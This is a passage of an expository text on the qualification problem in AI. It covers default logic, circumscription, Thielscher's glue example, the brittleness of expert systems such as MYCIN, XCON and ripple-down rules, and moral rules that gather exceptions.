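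The definition doesn't specify what the machine should do when there are two extensions. A credulous machine picks one and accepts everything in it. A sceptical machine accepts only what appears in every extension, so it draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist. Scepticism is the safer policy for a planner, as long as the extensions share most of their conclusions.

Neither policy accounts for how harmful a mistake would be. The engine rule applies the same way whether a failure would make someone late for work or strand an ambulance. A pilot expects the aircraft to work but still goes through the checklist. A program would need something besides default rules to decide when to make similar checks.

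### Circumscription

McCarthy's version of the engine rule uses an abnormality predicate, a symbol usually written Ab that stands for "something is unusual here":

Turned ∧ ¬Ab → Starts

Flat → Ab

Potato → Ab

These are ordinary sentences of classical logic, and the machine cannot predict anything from them alone because it cannot prove ¬Ab. Circumscription makes predictions possible by assuming that Ab is false wherever the facts allow.

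Logicians make this precise using models. A model is a complete possible situation in which all the machine's sentences are true. In one model of the sentences above, there is a potato in the tailpipe, Ab is true and the engine fails. In another, there is no potato, Ab is false and the engine starts. A model is minimal if no other model lacks some of its abnormalities without adding new ones. The machine's conclusions are the sentences that are true in every minimal model.

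Suppose the programmer gives the machine only the fact that someone turned the key. Some models contain no abnormality, so these are the minimal ones, and the engine starts in all of them. Once the programmer adds the fact about the potato, Ab is true in every model. The engine rule no longer applies, so the engine starts in some minimal models and fails in others. The machine therefore stops predicting that the engine starts, but it doesn't predict that the engine fails. For that prediction, the programmer would also have to include Potato → ¬Starts.

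This calculation depends on which models the machine may compare. McCarthy's 1980 definition compares two models only if they agree on everything except the predicate being minimised. Under that definition, the machine cannot compare a model where the car is abnormal and fails to start with one where the car is normal and starts, so both count as minimal. Later versions let the other facts vary, as the engine rule requires.

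McCarthy also stated circumscription as a formula. Let A(P) be a description of the world that uses the predicate P, and let A(Φ) be the same description with some other condition Φ in place of P:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

If the description remains true with Φ in place of P, and everything that satisfies Φ also satisfies P, then only things that satisfy Φ satisfy P. For example, suppose the description is "A, B and C are blocks", P means "is a block", and Φ means "is A, B or C". Both conditions hold, so A, B and C are the only blocks. If the description also includes "D is a block", the substitution makes it false, and the conclusion no longer follows.

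Circumscription allows the general conclusion that nothing is on block A. Some default systems can't reach this conclusion. A system that assumes x is not on y unless a sentence states that it is can conclude only that each named block isn't on A.

His example of an action is moving block A onto block C. The rule is that A ends up on C unless something prevents the move. The program has sentences about three kinds of obstacle: one of the objects is not a block, something is on top of one of them, or A is too heavy. It collects these sentences, circumscribes "prevents", and concludes that these are the only possible obstacles. If A and C are blocks with nothing on top of them and A isn't too heavy, nothing prevents the move.

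According to McCarthy, every such conclusion is correct only if the machine has "taken into account" all the relevant facts. A fact can be missing because nobody entered it. It can also be in the machine's memory but not among the sentences collected for this particular inference, and McCarthy notes that the result depends on how well the program finds them. If a program has stored the fact that its gripper is wet but doesn't retrieve it when planning the move, it will make the same mistake as a program that never had the fact.

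The results of circumscription also depend on the vocabulary used to state the facts. It gives different results when the same facts about a pile of blocks are stated with "on", with "above", or with heights and positions. McCarthy compares this choice to choosing a coordinate system in physics, but unlike a change of coordinates, which doesn't affect physical predictions, a change of predicates can change the machine's conclusions.

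If a rule system uses a single predicate, Ab, to mark a car as abnormal, a broken radio is enough to block the prediction that the car will start. Programmers therefore give Ab an argument that names the respect in which something is abnormal, so a car can be abnormal as a source of music but normal as a means of transport.

### Adding an exception without surgery

With the abnormality predicate, a discovery about rewired ignitions requires only one new sentence, Rewired → Ab, and the engine rule doesn't change. McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, calls a formalism elaboration tolerant to the extent that you can change what it represents without starting over. The best case is a change that only adds sentences, as here. He calls the alternative "brain surgery", and he treats tolerance of added preconditions as a test that any good solution to the qualification problem should pass.

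His test material consists of about twenty variants of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. In one, there is an oar on each bank, and one person can row with a single oar, but two people need both. Anyone who hears that sentence understands the new puzzle. Amarel's three digits can't represent it, because they allow only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, none of which records where the oars are.

In another variant, one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk across the water. McCarthy handles this in his own formalisation by changing the sentence that limits the boat to two people so that Jesus doesn't count towards the limit. He then criticises this fix because only someone who already knows the exact form of the sentence can make it. Even raising the number of missionaries from three to four requires small edits to the logical sentences, although in English it takes one sentence.

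McCarthy admitted that he did not know how to write a formalisation that tolerated all or even most of his variants of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. An abnormality predicate works well for adding obstacles to an action that the author marked in advance as liable to fail. It does not help with a new kind of action, or with a property that the author treated as permanent but that can change, as when three missionaries convert a lone cannibal.

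### The glue example

The method can also go wrong even when the author has written every relevant sentence correctly. Thielscher shows this with an example involving a robot called Robbie, two blocks and some glue. Robbie may move a block if the block and its destination are clear, unless the block is abnormally immovable or his gripper is abnormally out of order. He may glue a clear block to the table if he has glue, unless either of those abnormalities is present or the glue is abnormally unusable. When gluing is possible, the block ends up glued to the table, and a glued block is abnormally immovable.

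At the start, block A is on the table, A and B are both clear, and Robbie has glue. Nothing suggests that anything is wrong. There are three sensible predictions:

1. If Robbie tries to move A onto B now, he will succeed.
2. If he tries to glue A to the table now, he will succeed.
3. If he glues A to the table and then tries to move it onto B, he will fail.

A machine that minimises abnormality can't draw any of these conclusions. If nothing is abnormal at the start, the gluing works, and A becomes abnormal because it is glued to the table. So every model contains at least one abnormality, and any model with exactly one is minimal.

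There are four ways to have just one:

| The single abnormality | Moving A now | Gluing A now | Moving A after the gluing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is immovable after the gluing | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| A is immovable at the start | fails | fails | may succeed |
| The gripper is out of order at the start | fails | fails | may succeed |
| The glue is unusable at the start | succeeds | fails | may succeed |

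Only the top row describes what anyone would expect. In the other three, the gluing fails for no reason, but this avoids the later abnormality of an immovable block. Because one abnormality replaces the other, all four models are minimal. Counting abnormalities doesn't help either, because each model has one.

The machine infers only what is true in every minimal model. Moving A now fails in two rows, gluing fails in three, and moving A afterwards can succeed in three, so the machine can't make any of the three predictions. Thielscher points out that no single action is possible in every minimal model, so the robot cannot act. He calls the three unwanted models anomalous.

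The same thing happens in an example from Thielscher's *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (1996), in which someone tries to put a potato into a tailpipe and then start the engine. The machine should conclude that the potato goes in and the engine fails to start. But it can instead conclude that the potato unexpectedly couldn't be inserted, perhaps because it was too heavy to lift, and so avoid treating the engine as abnormal.

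Thielscher credits Vladimir Lifschitz with discovering the defect in 1987. That same year, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published the Yale shooting problem, a closely related counterexample to attempted solutions of the frame problem. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a turkey. A machine that minimises changes should predict that the turkey dies, but it also accepts a model in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the turkey survives.

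### Thielscher's causal repair

Unlike the other three abnormalities, the expected one has a cause. Gluing a block to a table explains why the block won't move afterwards, but nothing explains why the glue or the gripper should have failed at the start. Most people would hardly call the glued block abnormal, since it behaves as a glued block should. Thielscher's repair is to have the machine assume away only the abnormalities that have no cause.

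For this to work, actions must be able to cause abnormalities, just as they can change a block's position. Gluing A to the table directly makes it glued, which in turn makes it immovable because of the glue. The abnormality lasts until something removes it, so if Robbie glues A, stacks other blocks for a while and comes back, A is still stuck. Each abnormality is also tied to a specific cause, so dissolving the glue removes only the abnormality caused by the glue, and a block that was also jammed remains immovable.

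Thielscher then adds default rules, in Reiter's form but with no prerequisite. In words, they are:

: x is not abnormal at the start / x is not abnormal at the start

: no outside cause makes x abnormal in situation s / no outside cause makes x abnormal in situation s

A companion rule makes the same assumption about outside causes that would remove an abnormality. Applied to the glue example, the rules produce these steps:

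1. By default, nothing is abnormal at the start, so Robbie can move A and can also glue it.
2. If he glues it, the gluing has its normal effect, and A becomes immovable because of the glue.
3. This doesn't conflict with any of the defaults, which cover only the initial situation and outside causes. All of them apply together.
4. There is a single extension, and it contains all three sensible predictions.

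Under the old method, the machine could assume an abnormality at the start to avoid one later. Doing so no longer helps, because the later abnormality is not penalized, and assuming an uncaused one at the start would mean giving up a default unnecessarily.

An older remedy, Yoav Shoham's chronological ignorance, prefers models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. It gives the right answer for the glue, because the unexplained failures come before the immovable block. It gives the wrong answer when an action has an uncertain outcome. In an example that Thielscher takes from Erik Sandewall, you park in a neighbourhood where someone is known to put potatoes into tailpipes. After an hour, there may or may not be a potato in yours. A machine using chronological ignorance would rule out the potato, because it delays abnormalities as long as possible.

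Thielscher's method is more careful. If Robbie exposes his glue to the air, it may dry out. Since the exposure would be a cause of the drying, the defaults don't exclude it, and the machine stops assuming that the glue will work. It still makes that assumption as long as the glue stays sealed.

The idea of using causes predates this repair. In *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, Lifschitz (1987) described the causal connections between actions and changes, and claimed to solve both the qualification problem and the frame problem with only simple forms of circumscription. Thielscher evidently did not think this settled the matter, since he wrote in 2001 that the main theoretical result about the qualification problem was still negative. *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents* belongs to a line of work, going back to Fangzhen Lin in 1995, that also distinguishes between a fact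 being true and being caused. In one of these systems, the basic rule has the form "if F is true, then G is caused."

The repair is convincing for the anomaly it targets, and Thielscher proves that the glue example has only one extension. However, in addition to stating that glued blocks don't move, the rule author must now tell the machine that gluing makes them immovable, and must already have working solutions to the frame and ramification problems.

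### Choosing between defaults

Suppose that Robbie tries to move A onto B, with no glue in sight, and the move fails. The machine must then give up at least one default. In one extension A is immovable and the gripper works, and in another the gripper is broken and A can be moved. A sceptical machine infers that exactly one of the two is at fault, because one abnormality is enough to explain the failure. That is a reasonable guess if faults are unrelated, but a poor one if a single accident tends to damage both the gripper and the block.

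The machine still has no basis for choosing between fetching another block and calling for a mechanic. A priority ordering, which ranks defaults to decide which wins when two conflict, can settle this. If the makers of the toy blocks made sure they could all be moved, then "this block is movable" should rank above "the gripper works". Thielscher uses an existing version of Reiter's logic that supports such priorities. Roughly, an extension is preferred if, for every default that only a rival applies, it applies a higher-ranked default that the rival doesn't. This test selects the extension with the broken gripper over the one with the immovable block.

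A fixed ranking of individual defaults isn't always enough. If Robbie drops a block once, an accident is more likely than a slippery block, so he should assume an accident and try again. If he drops the same block twice, a slippery block is more likely than two accidents. No such ranking can express this, because the order between two defaults stays the same whatever else has happened. Thielscher therefore ranks sets of defaults, and he proves that the machine then predicts success on the second attempt and concludes after a second failure that the block is slippery.

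Somebody has to supply these rankings, although in some conflicts the machine can work out the order by preferring the more specific rule. On the keyboard where holding Alt changes what the "a" key does, every press of "a" with Alt is also a press of "a", but some presses of "a" don't involve Alt, so the Alt rule is more specific and wins. Poole (1985) formally defined this preference in *On the Comparison of Theories*. He treats defaults as hypotheses that a scientific theory might use to explain a result, and prefers the explanation that rests on more specific knowledge. Tenenberg and Weber apply much the same preference to their statistics.

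Specificity works best for exceptions to a rule, where the exceptional cases form a subgroup of the cases the rule covers. It doesn't settle the Nixon case, because neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subgroup of the other. It doesn't settle the Robbie case either, because neither "blocks are movable" nor "grippers work" is a special case of the other. When two independent rules conflict, the rules' author must still decide which matters more. With n rules, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might need a decision. A hundred rules make 4,950 pairs, although most of them will never conflict.

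### The price in computation

People use defaults because they save effort. A driver who assumes that the car will start hasn't thought about a blocked tailpipe. A machine that applies a default rule correctly has the harder task of confirming that the rule's justification is consistent with everything it believes.

Even in a simple language, where every sentence is built from statements that are true or false, a machine can have an enormous number of combinations of defaults to consider. Twenty defaults have 2²⁰ subsets, or 1,048,576, and the machine might end up applying any of them. It has to test each candidate subset for consistency, which is itself a hard problem.

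Gottlob (1992), in *Complexity Results for Nonmonotonic Logics*, worked out how hard it is to decide whether a default theory has an extension, whether a given sentence is in at least one extension, and whether it is in all of them. The usual point of comparison is the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check once someone has guessed them, such as finding a situation in which a given sentence is true. The first two questions are complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class one level above NP, which means that they are as hard as any problem in it. In Σ₂ᵖ, checking a guess can itself be as hard as a problem in NP. The third question is complete for Π₂ᵖ, which contains the same problems as Σ₂ᵖ with the yes and no answers swapped. Default reasoning is therefore harder than ordinary deduction in the same language, unless these classes coincide with lower ones, which most computer scientists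 doubt.

Stillman (1992), in *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics*, found that deciding whether a statement belongs to at least one extension, or to all of them, is just as hard when the rules are restricted to normal defaults. If the language also has variables and "for all", no program can answer these questions correctly in every case.

These results describe the worst case, and a small, well-behaved set of rules may be easy. A database that assumes unlisted flights don't exist needs only a quick search, which supports Reiter's early claim that some kinds of default have computational advantages. Researchers have also found practical ways to tackle the harder cases. Lifschitz and Yang's *Translating First-Order Causal Theories into Answer Set Programming*, for instance, converts causal descriptions of actions into a form that general-purpose solvers can process. Thielscher also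 reports that a program based on his theory has controlled robots successfully, though he gives no performance figures.

He acknowledges that his theory leaves the computational problem open. He wants a machine that doesn't consider the possible obstacles to an action unless something hints at one. He tries replacing the whole list of abnormalities with a single assumption, "this action is normal". This shortens the rule for moving a block but saves no computation, because a standard reasoning program still has to go through each abnormality that the definition of "normal" covers to check that the assumption is consistent. He suspects that the answer needs a different, parallel computer architecture, in which a constraint stays inactive until some piece of information activates it.

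### Obstacles without a name

Defaults remove one of the three difficulties that Ginsberg and Smith distinguished, the need to write down every qualification before using a rule. An author can start using the engine rule with two exceptions and add the rest as drivers discover them. Defaults only reduce the difficulty of checking qualifications. Nobody has to inspect the tailpipe before each journey, but the machine still has to search its knowledge base for a reason the engine would not start, and that search can take a great deal of computation.

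Default rules do not solve the problem of missing vocabulary. A driver who sees a child push a potato into the tailpipe immediately stops expecting the car to start. A machine with no symbols for potatoes or blocked exhausts cannot record what happened. Nothing in its memory blocks the engine rule, so it predicts that the car will start with the same confidence as on any other morning. The rule has worked as its author intended, because it tests whether the machine has a record of an obstacle.

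After the engine fails, a catch-all abnormality is of some use because it lets the machine record that something was wrong without identifying the cause, and so avoid a contradiction. Thielscher also allows for failures that remain unexplained after the machine has excluded every cause in its rules. He calls these failures miraculous. The machine accepts them only as a last resort, and they may disappear again without any visible change. For example, if an undetected potato in the tailpipe stopped the engine and a neighbour removed it overnight, the machine would record a miraculous failure followed by a spontaneous recovery.

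## Brittleness: what happened to expert systems as their exceptions grew

An expert system is a program that uses a specialist's knowledge, written as rules, to give advice or make decisions. The logics of default reasoning assume that somebody writes sensible rules and adds exceptions as they turn up. In the 1980s, companies and hospitals began to rely on expert systems in their daily work, and the people who maintained the systems found out how hard it is to write and update rules this way.

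Expert systems were often criticised as brittle because they tended to fail abruptly, and without detecting the failure, on cases their designers had not foreseen. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called such programs "brittle" because they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't detect their own limitations.

Brittleness can come from a missing exception. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, by Compton, Preston and colleagues, repeats a possibly apocryphal story about an expert system that concluded from laboratory results that a man was pregnant, because its rules didn't include the fact that only women become pregnant. One extra clause would prevent this error. A system may also be unable to detect cases outside its field, so it gives a routine answer to a question its builders never meant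 it to handle. An extra clause doesn't fix that problem, and it can interact with existing rules and change the answer in cases the system used to get right.

### MYCIN and cholera

MYCIN's builders designed it for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Within that field, McCarthy reports, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. Cholera is an infection of the gut, but a user can still tell MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines. MYCIN then recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of untreated diarrhoea long before that.

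A programmer could add an exception for cholera, but adding the reason for it would be much harder, because MYCIN's rules can refer only to things like bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. They can't refer to illness or death, so nobody could write "unless the patient will die before the drug works". The program also barely represents patients. It asks for many facts about one patient but never compares two, so McCarthy thought it would be difficult to modify it to learn from experience.

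If a physician enters a bacterium that is not in MYCIN's vocabulary, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, which scientists came to understand only after the program was finished, MYCIN replies "unrecognized response". This reply is unhelpful but safe. A cholera case is more dangerous because MYCIN accepts the name and has rules that match it, and a match looks the same whether or not the rules cover the disease properly.

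How much this matters depends on who is using the program. MYCIN never went into production use. McCarthy asked specialists whether it would be appropriate to sell it to doctors on cassettes. Some said yes, if somebody kept it up to date with new tests, diagnoses and antibiotics. Others thought it nowhere near usable, because it could not detect cases beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that they partly underrated doctors, since a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needs treating and look up how elsewhere. His draft *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983) makes the general point that until programs have some common sense, a human has to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation.

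### XCON and its changing rules

XCON, at first called R1, had the narrower job of working out how the parts of each computer ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) fitted together. Customers could order the parts in many combinations. A typical system had about 90 components, according to McDermott (1981), in *R1*, and DEC's manufacturing organisation had used the program regularly since January 1980.

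*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it.

Most of the yearly change in XCON's rules probably came from changes in the products rather than from the qualification problem. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues built a similar program, PROSE, for AT&T's telephone equipment. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), they reported that the knowledge about some products changed almost as fast as XCON's, because the company kept changing the products in response to the market. A rule about a cabinet that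 the company no longer sells may have been correct when someone wrote it, and even a complete list of exceptions would not have kept it up to date.

XCON is better evidence about rules that interact. Suppose one rule puts a network card in slot 4, and someone adds a rule that installs extra memory in the first free slot. Each rule is sensible on its own, but if the program applies the new rule first, the memory may take the slot that the network card needs. XCON's builders wrote it in OPS5, a general-purpose rule language. According to *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, programmers using such tools could add a rule very easily, but new rules "invariably affected the prior performance of the system".

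6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs, too many for anyone to inspect. DEC's product knowledge was also too complex for one person to maintain, so the company divided the rules into modules and let maintainers specialise.

Wright and colleagues avoided some of these problems by writing constraints where XCON had rules for each step. One shelf in their equipment has seven slots, which signal packs and monitoring packs share. A single formula covers every combination:

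signal packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs

This works for the same reason as Ginsberg and Smith's constraint that two blocks can't be in one place. Their language also flagged many contradictions before anyone used the rules. But some of AT&T's constraints came from marketing, and others were meant to make ordering easier. Nobody could derive these from the equipment's physical structure, so someone had to know about them and write them down.

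### GARVAN-ES1 and reasons taken out of context

Thyroid tests presumably change more slowly than a computer catalogue, so a program that interprets them is a better place to look for missed exceptions. GARVAN-ES1, which interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, added clinical comments to laboratory reports to help general practitioners manage their patients. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes it as one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use. Its maintainers worked on it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989.

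Compton and Jansen examined why one expert system was so hard to maintain and concluded that the problem came from how experts explain themselves. They held that experts justify why a decision is correct but never report how they reached it, and that the justification varies with the context in which someone asks for it.

A pathologist might say that a patient has an underactive thyroid because her TSH is high. (TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and its level rises when the thyroid makes too little thyroid hormone.) The pathologist's explanation accurately and completely answers the question "why isn't this result normal?" If a programmer turns it into a rule for every patient, the rule needs exceptions, such as one for people already taking thyroid hormone. The pathologist knew about those people but had no reason to mention them when explaining one patient's result.

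This is a more ordinary source of exceptions than McCarthy's sea monsters. Experts already know much of what their rules leave out, and they can state it once they see a case where it matters. Interviewing them for longer before such cases arise is a poor substitute. Compton and colleagues observe that most possible combinations of test results may never occur, and that experts' answers become rather speculative when results are outside their experience.

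### Ripple-down rules

Compton and Jansen's remedy was a system of ripple-down rules, in which nobody edits or deletes a rule. When the system gives a wrong answer for a case, the expert adds a new rule as an exception to the one that produced the answer, and the program stores that case with the new rule as its "cornerstone case".

Here is a simplified thyroid example with four rules, each an exception to the one above it:

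- Rule 0: for every patient, make no comment.
  - Rule 1: if TSH is high, report an underactive thyroid. (Cornerstone case: Anna)
    - Rule 2: if the patient takes thyroid hormone, report that the dose may be too low. (Cornerstone case: Ben)
      - Rule 3: if the treatment began less than six weeks ago, report that it is too early to judge the dose. (Cornerstone case: Carla)

The tree grows like this:

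1. At first there is only rule 0. Anna has a high TSH, so "no comment" is wrong, and the pathologist adds rule 1.
2. Ben also has a high TSH, but he has taken thyroid hormone for a year. His doctor already knows about his thyroid and needs to hear about the dose. The program lists the differences between Ben's case and Anna's, and the pathologist picks the treatment as the condition for rule 2.
3. Carla started treatment two weeks ago, and her TSH has not had time to fall. The pathologist rejects the comment about the dose and picks the starting date, which distinguishes Carla from Ben, as the condition for rule 3.

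To interpret a new report, the program starts at the top, moves down as long as the conditions hold, and gives the conclusion of the last rule that applied. An untreated patient with a high TSH therefore gets the comment from rule 1. Adding rule 3 cannot change that, because the program reaches rule 3 only through rule 2.

As in default logic, the exceptions stay outside the rules they modify. An exception always outranks the rule above it in the tree, so the tree's structure sets the priority order.

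The restriction to one branch also makes extra work for the expert. If the same fact matters under ten different rules, the expert has to add it ten times. Richards describes a tree of five rules that identify animals. If the expert later wants this kind of tree to name the type of animal too, such as mammal or amphibian, he has to override every rule, which doubles the total to ten.

Patching can also preserve a poor rule. In another of Richards's examples, an expert writes a rule that an animal with black spots is a leopard, then meets a spotted toad. He can add an exception for animals with short back legs. The system will now classify the toad correctly, but it will define a leopard as something with black spots and no short back legs. Requiring black spots and a growl would have been more sensible.

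The comparison with a cornerstone case does not protect every earlier answer either. Compton and colleagues point out that an expert may choose a condition that separates the new patient from the stored one but still changes the conclusion for other patients whom the old rule handled correctly. Storing every case would prevent this, and one of their colleagues had suggested doing so from the early days of the method.

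### Detecting unfamiliar cases

An expert can only correct a mistake that someone has noticed, so Compton and colleagues tried to make the program flag suspicious cases. For each path through the tree, the program records the values from earlier cases, as a list for an attribute like sex and as a range for a number like a hormone level. If a new case follows the same path but has a value outside the record, the program adds a warning to its conclusion. If the expert accepts the conclusion, the program records the new value. Otherwise, the expert writes a new rule.

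This could catch the pregnant man without any rule about who can become pregnant. If every earlier patient on the path to "pregnant" was a woman, the first man would trigger a warning.

In an early test, an expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The program warned about every case it got wrong, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40 percent of cases. For a larger test, Compton and colleagues used 21,822 thyroid cases, with 32 attributes and 60 possible classifications. They started with an empty set of ripple-down rules and replaced the human expert with a simulated one, based on rules that a learning program had extracted from the data.

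When the simulated expert corrected every error, the program warned of 92 percent of the errors. When the expert corrected only the errors that came with a warning, which is closer to how people would use such a system, the figure fell to 86 percent. Errors without a warning then made up 0.4 percent of all cases, and about 15 percent of cases produced an unnecessary warning.

Compton and colleagues found that nearly all of the 47 errors the program missed in the run with full correction involved results that were almost normal. One slightly abnormal value doesn't matter, but several together may change the diagnosis. The method misses such combinations because it checks each attribute separately, and each value was within the range the program had already recorded. It did worse on noughts and crosses, missing 28 percent of the errors, because the significance of an X in one square depends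 on what is in the others.

Recording combinations of values would catch more errors, but it would probably also produce more unnecessary warnings. The expert in the early test found that he could dismiss many warnings on obvious grounds. For example, a very high TSH is strong evidence of an underactive thyroid, so a patient having the highest TSH yet is no reason to doubt that diagnosis. Compton and colleagues suggest a second set of rules to cancel such warnings. These rules need exceptions too, so the rule "warn if a value is new" has its own qualification problem. Compton and colleagues argue that the regress stops there, because an exception to a cancellation restores the warning. The researchers had not yet tested the idea.

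### Whether the corrections run out

If exceptions ever run out, it should happen in a narrow field like thyroid tests. In the run where the simulated expert corrected only flagged errors, the system was wrong in about 610 cases, or 2.8 percent, even though it began with no rules.

But the design of the experiment made this result likely. The "correct" answers came from GARVAN-ES1, which has a finite set of rules, and the cases came from a period when the patterns of results did not seem to be changing. A system that only has to reproduce such a set will eventually have no exceptions left to find. The experiment shows that ripple-down rules can find exceptions efficiently, but a pathologist's judgement may not reduce to a finite set of rules.

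PEIRS, the first system of ripple-down rules in routine use, interpreted thyroid tests, blood gases and other chemical pathology reports. It gained over 950 rules during nine months of operation. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of his normal duties and needed no programming skills. This is strong evidence that the method makes exceptions easy to add. But we can infer little from this growth about whether exceptions run out, because the 950 rules include rules for new groups of tests as well as corrections to old rules.

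Laboratories later used the method on a much larger scale. Beamtree (2023), which sells a ripple-down system called RippleDown, reports that 185 sets of rules in 12 laboratories processed over 7.5 million reports between April and September 2011. Of these, 85.4 percent were sent out without a human check, and the rest, about 1.1 million, went to a person.

These figures come from the vendor. The 14.6 percent is the share of reports the system held back, not an error rate. It holds a report back if it doesn't recognise the pattern of results, or if a pathologist has written a rule requiring a check. The laboratories could therefore benefit from the system without completing the list of exceptions, as long as someone dealt with the reports it held back. The 85.4 percent doesn't measure how many of the reports it sent out were wrong.

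### More knowledge, or a different kind

An obvious way to prevent mistakes like the pregnant man is to give programs the facts that everybody knows. The American computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that expert systems were brittle because they had no general knowledge to fall back on when their specialised rules did not cover a case. Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write that knowledge down. According to Compton and colleagues, the plan was to build specialised systems on top of Cyc so that they could use its common sense to avoid stupid errors.

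The Cyc team worked for decades and entered millions of statements. The project found some commercial uses but did not become the shared foundation for expert systems that its founders had hoped for.

Even if it had, general knowledge would have addressed only some of the failures. It would probably help with the pregnant man, and with cholera if the program had concepts of illness and death, but it would not have given XCON information about next year's products. In a larger rule base, each new rule also has more rules to interact with. Compton and colleagues note that even apparently complete systems make stupid errors within their own field, where the missing knowledge is often specialised.

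McCarthy thought the form of the rules was a problem as well as their number. In his notes for a lecture, *What is common sense?* (1984), he considers a question he attributes to Feigenbaum, whether you can give a computer common sense just by adding a very large number of rules to an existing kind of expert system. He answers no, unless you cheat by using the rules to program a more sophisticated system.

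One of his examples is a rule for getting the salt at dinner. If you want the salt, can't politely reach it, and someone else can, say "please pass the salt". A robot with this rule has no alternative if the person near the salt doesn't understand English, whereas a human guest might try French. A programmer could add an exception for French speakers, but the guest doesn't need one, because he knows what the request is for.

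McCarthy also points out that expert systems often reason from evidence to causes, as in "if a trash can is on its side, a dog knocked it over", whereas our stable general knowledge runs from causes to effects. A dog can knock over a trash can, but so can a child, and so might a meter reader running away from a radio programme that he mistook for a ferocious dog. Nobody would have written a rule that infers the radio from the fallen can, yet anyone can follow the explanation the first time they hear it. Adding more rules from evidence to causes would only cover the causes that someone had already thought of.

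In his outline for the lecture, McCarthy nevertheless wrote that Feigenbaum would be right once there was a good framework for representing knowledge. McCarthy still wanted to write common sense down, but in a more flexible language than the expert systems of the time used.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of artificial intelligence, rejected this aim too. He argued that everyday rules hold only "other things being equal", and that nobody can fully spell out what the other things are, or what counts as equal. Any rule that tries to do so will need the same clause, leading to a regress. According to Dreyfus, people avoid the regress through a practical understanding of their situation that does not consist of rules. If he is right, a larger version of Cyc would only postpone the problem.

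Cyc's disappointing outcome fits Dreyfus's view, but it also fits McCarthy's view that the available languages were inadequate. A supporter of Lenat could reply that a few million statements were too few. That may be true, but if every failure is blamed on too little knowledge, no failure could count against the plan.

Dreyfus has to explain how a finite set of rules can handle most of a laboratory's reports. He could answer that people do the work that rules cannot do. They decided which measurements belong in a report, and they deal with the patterns the system doesn't recognise. This is a reasonable answer for pathology, but it concedes that rules can do a great deal once people have set up the task.

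## Moral rules that gather "unless" clauses

Moral rules collect exceptions much as the thyroid rules did, one awkward case at a time. Suppose you have borrowed a book from a friend. You ought to return it, but Väyrynen (2006), in *Moral Generalism*, points out that the loan gives you no reason at all to do so if he stole the book from the library. So the rule needs an exception for stolen goods. Now suppose your friend has confessed to the librarian and promised to bring the book back this afternoon. You ought to give it to him after all. If you then find out that he means to sell it on the way, you ought not to. With these clauses inside it, "return what you have borrowed" has become:

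Borrowed ∧ (¬Stolen ∨ (Confessed ∧ ¬Selling)) → Return

Each new fact has reversed the verdict, and the rule still has no clause for Plato's mad friend.

Other moral rules gain exceptions in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* uses the rule against killing, which has an exception for self-defence. That exception has its own exception for people who use far more force than they need. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), describe a broken promise that seems wrong until we learn that breaking it saved a life, and seems wrong again once we learn that many more people died as a result.

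Ginsberg and Smith had this trouble with blocks joined by a rod, and they found a single constraint that generated every exception. The exceptions for the book seem to work the same way, since they all follow from the principle that the book should get back to its rightful owner. This principle gives the wrong answer about the mad friend, because he is the rightful owner of his weapons. A single constraint behind all the exceptions would have to be much broader.

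### Duties that can be outweighed

In 1930, the British philosopher W. D. Ross rejected the idea that each moral rule settles what to do. He held that a rule like "keep your promises" identifies a prima facie duty, a consideration that makes an act a duty unless a weightier duty opposes it. His list of these duties also included making amends, gratitude, justice, helping others and not harming them.

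Ross therefore needs no exception clause for Plato's mad friend. He can treat the case as a conflict of duties, in which the duty to repay the debt remains but the duty to prevent harm outweighs it for now.

Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, explains that Ross kept the older picture's idea of exceptionless rules, but as rules about what counts for or against an act. Ross denied that any type of act is wrong in all circumstances, because wrongness depends on everything at stake. But he thought that a short list of act types are prima facie duties in all circumstances.

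The difficulty returns when duties conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Ross did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what we ought to do overall. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, notes that keeping a promise perhaps usually outweighs making people happier, but you should break a promise to meet someone for lunch if you pass a car accident and can help the victim. Any fixed ranking of these two duties gets one of the cases wrong, just as no fixed ranking of single defaults worked for the robot that dropped the same block twice. Someone who knows Ross's whole list of duties still has to judge each conflict individually.

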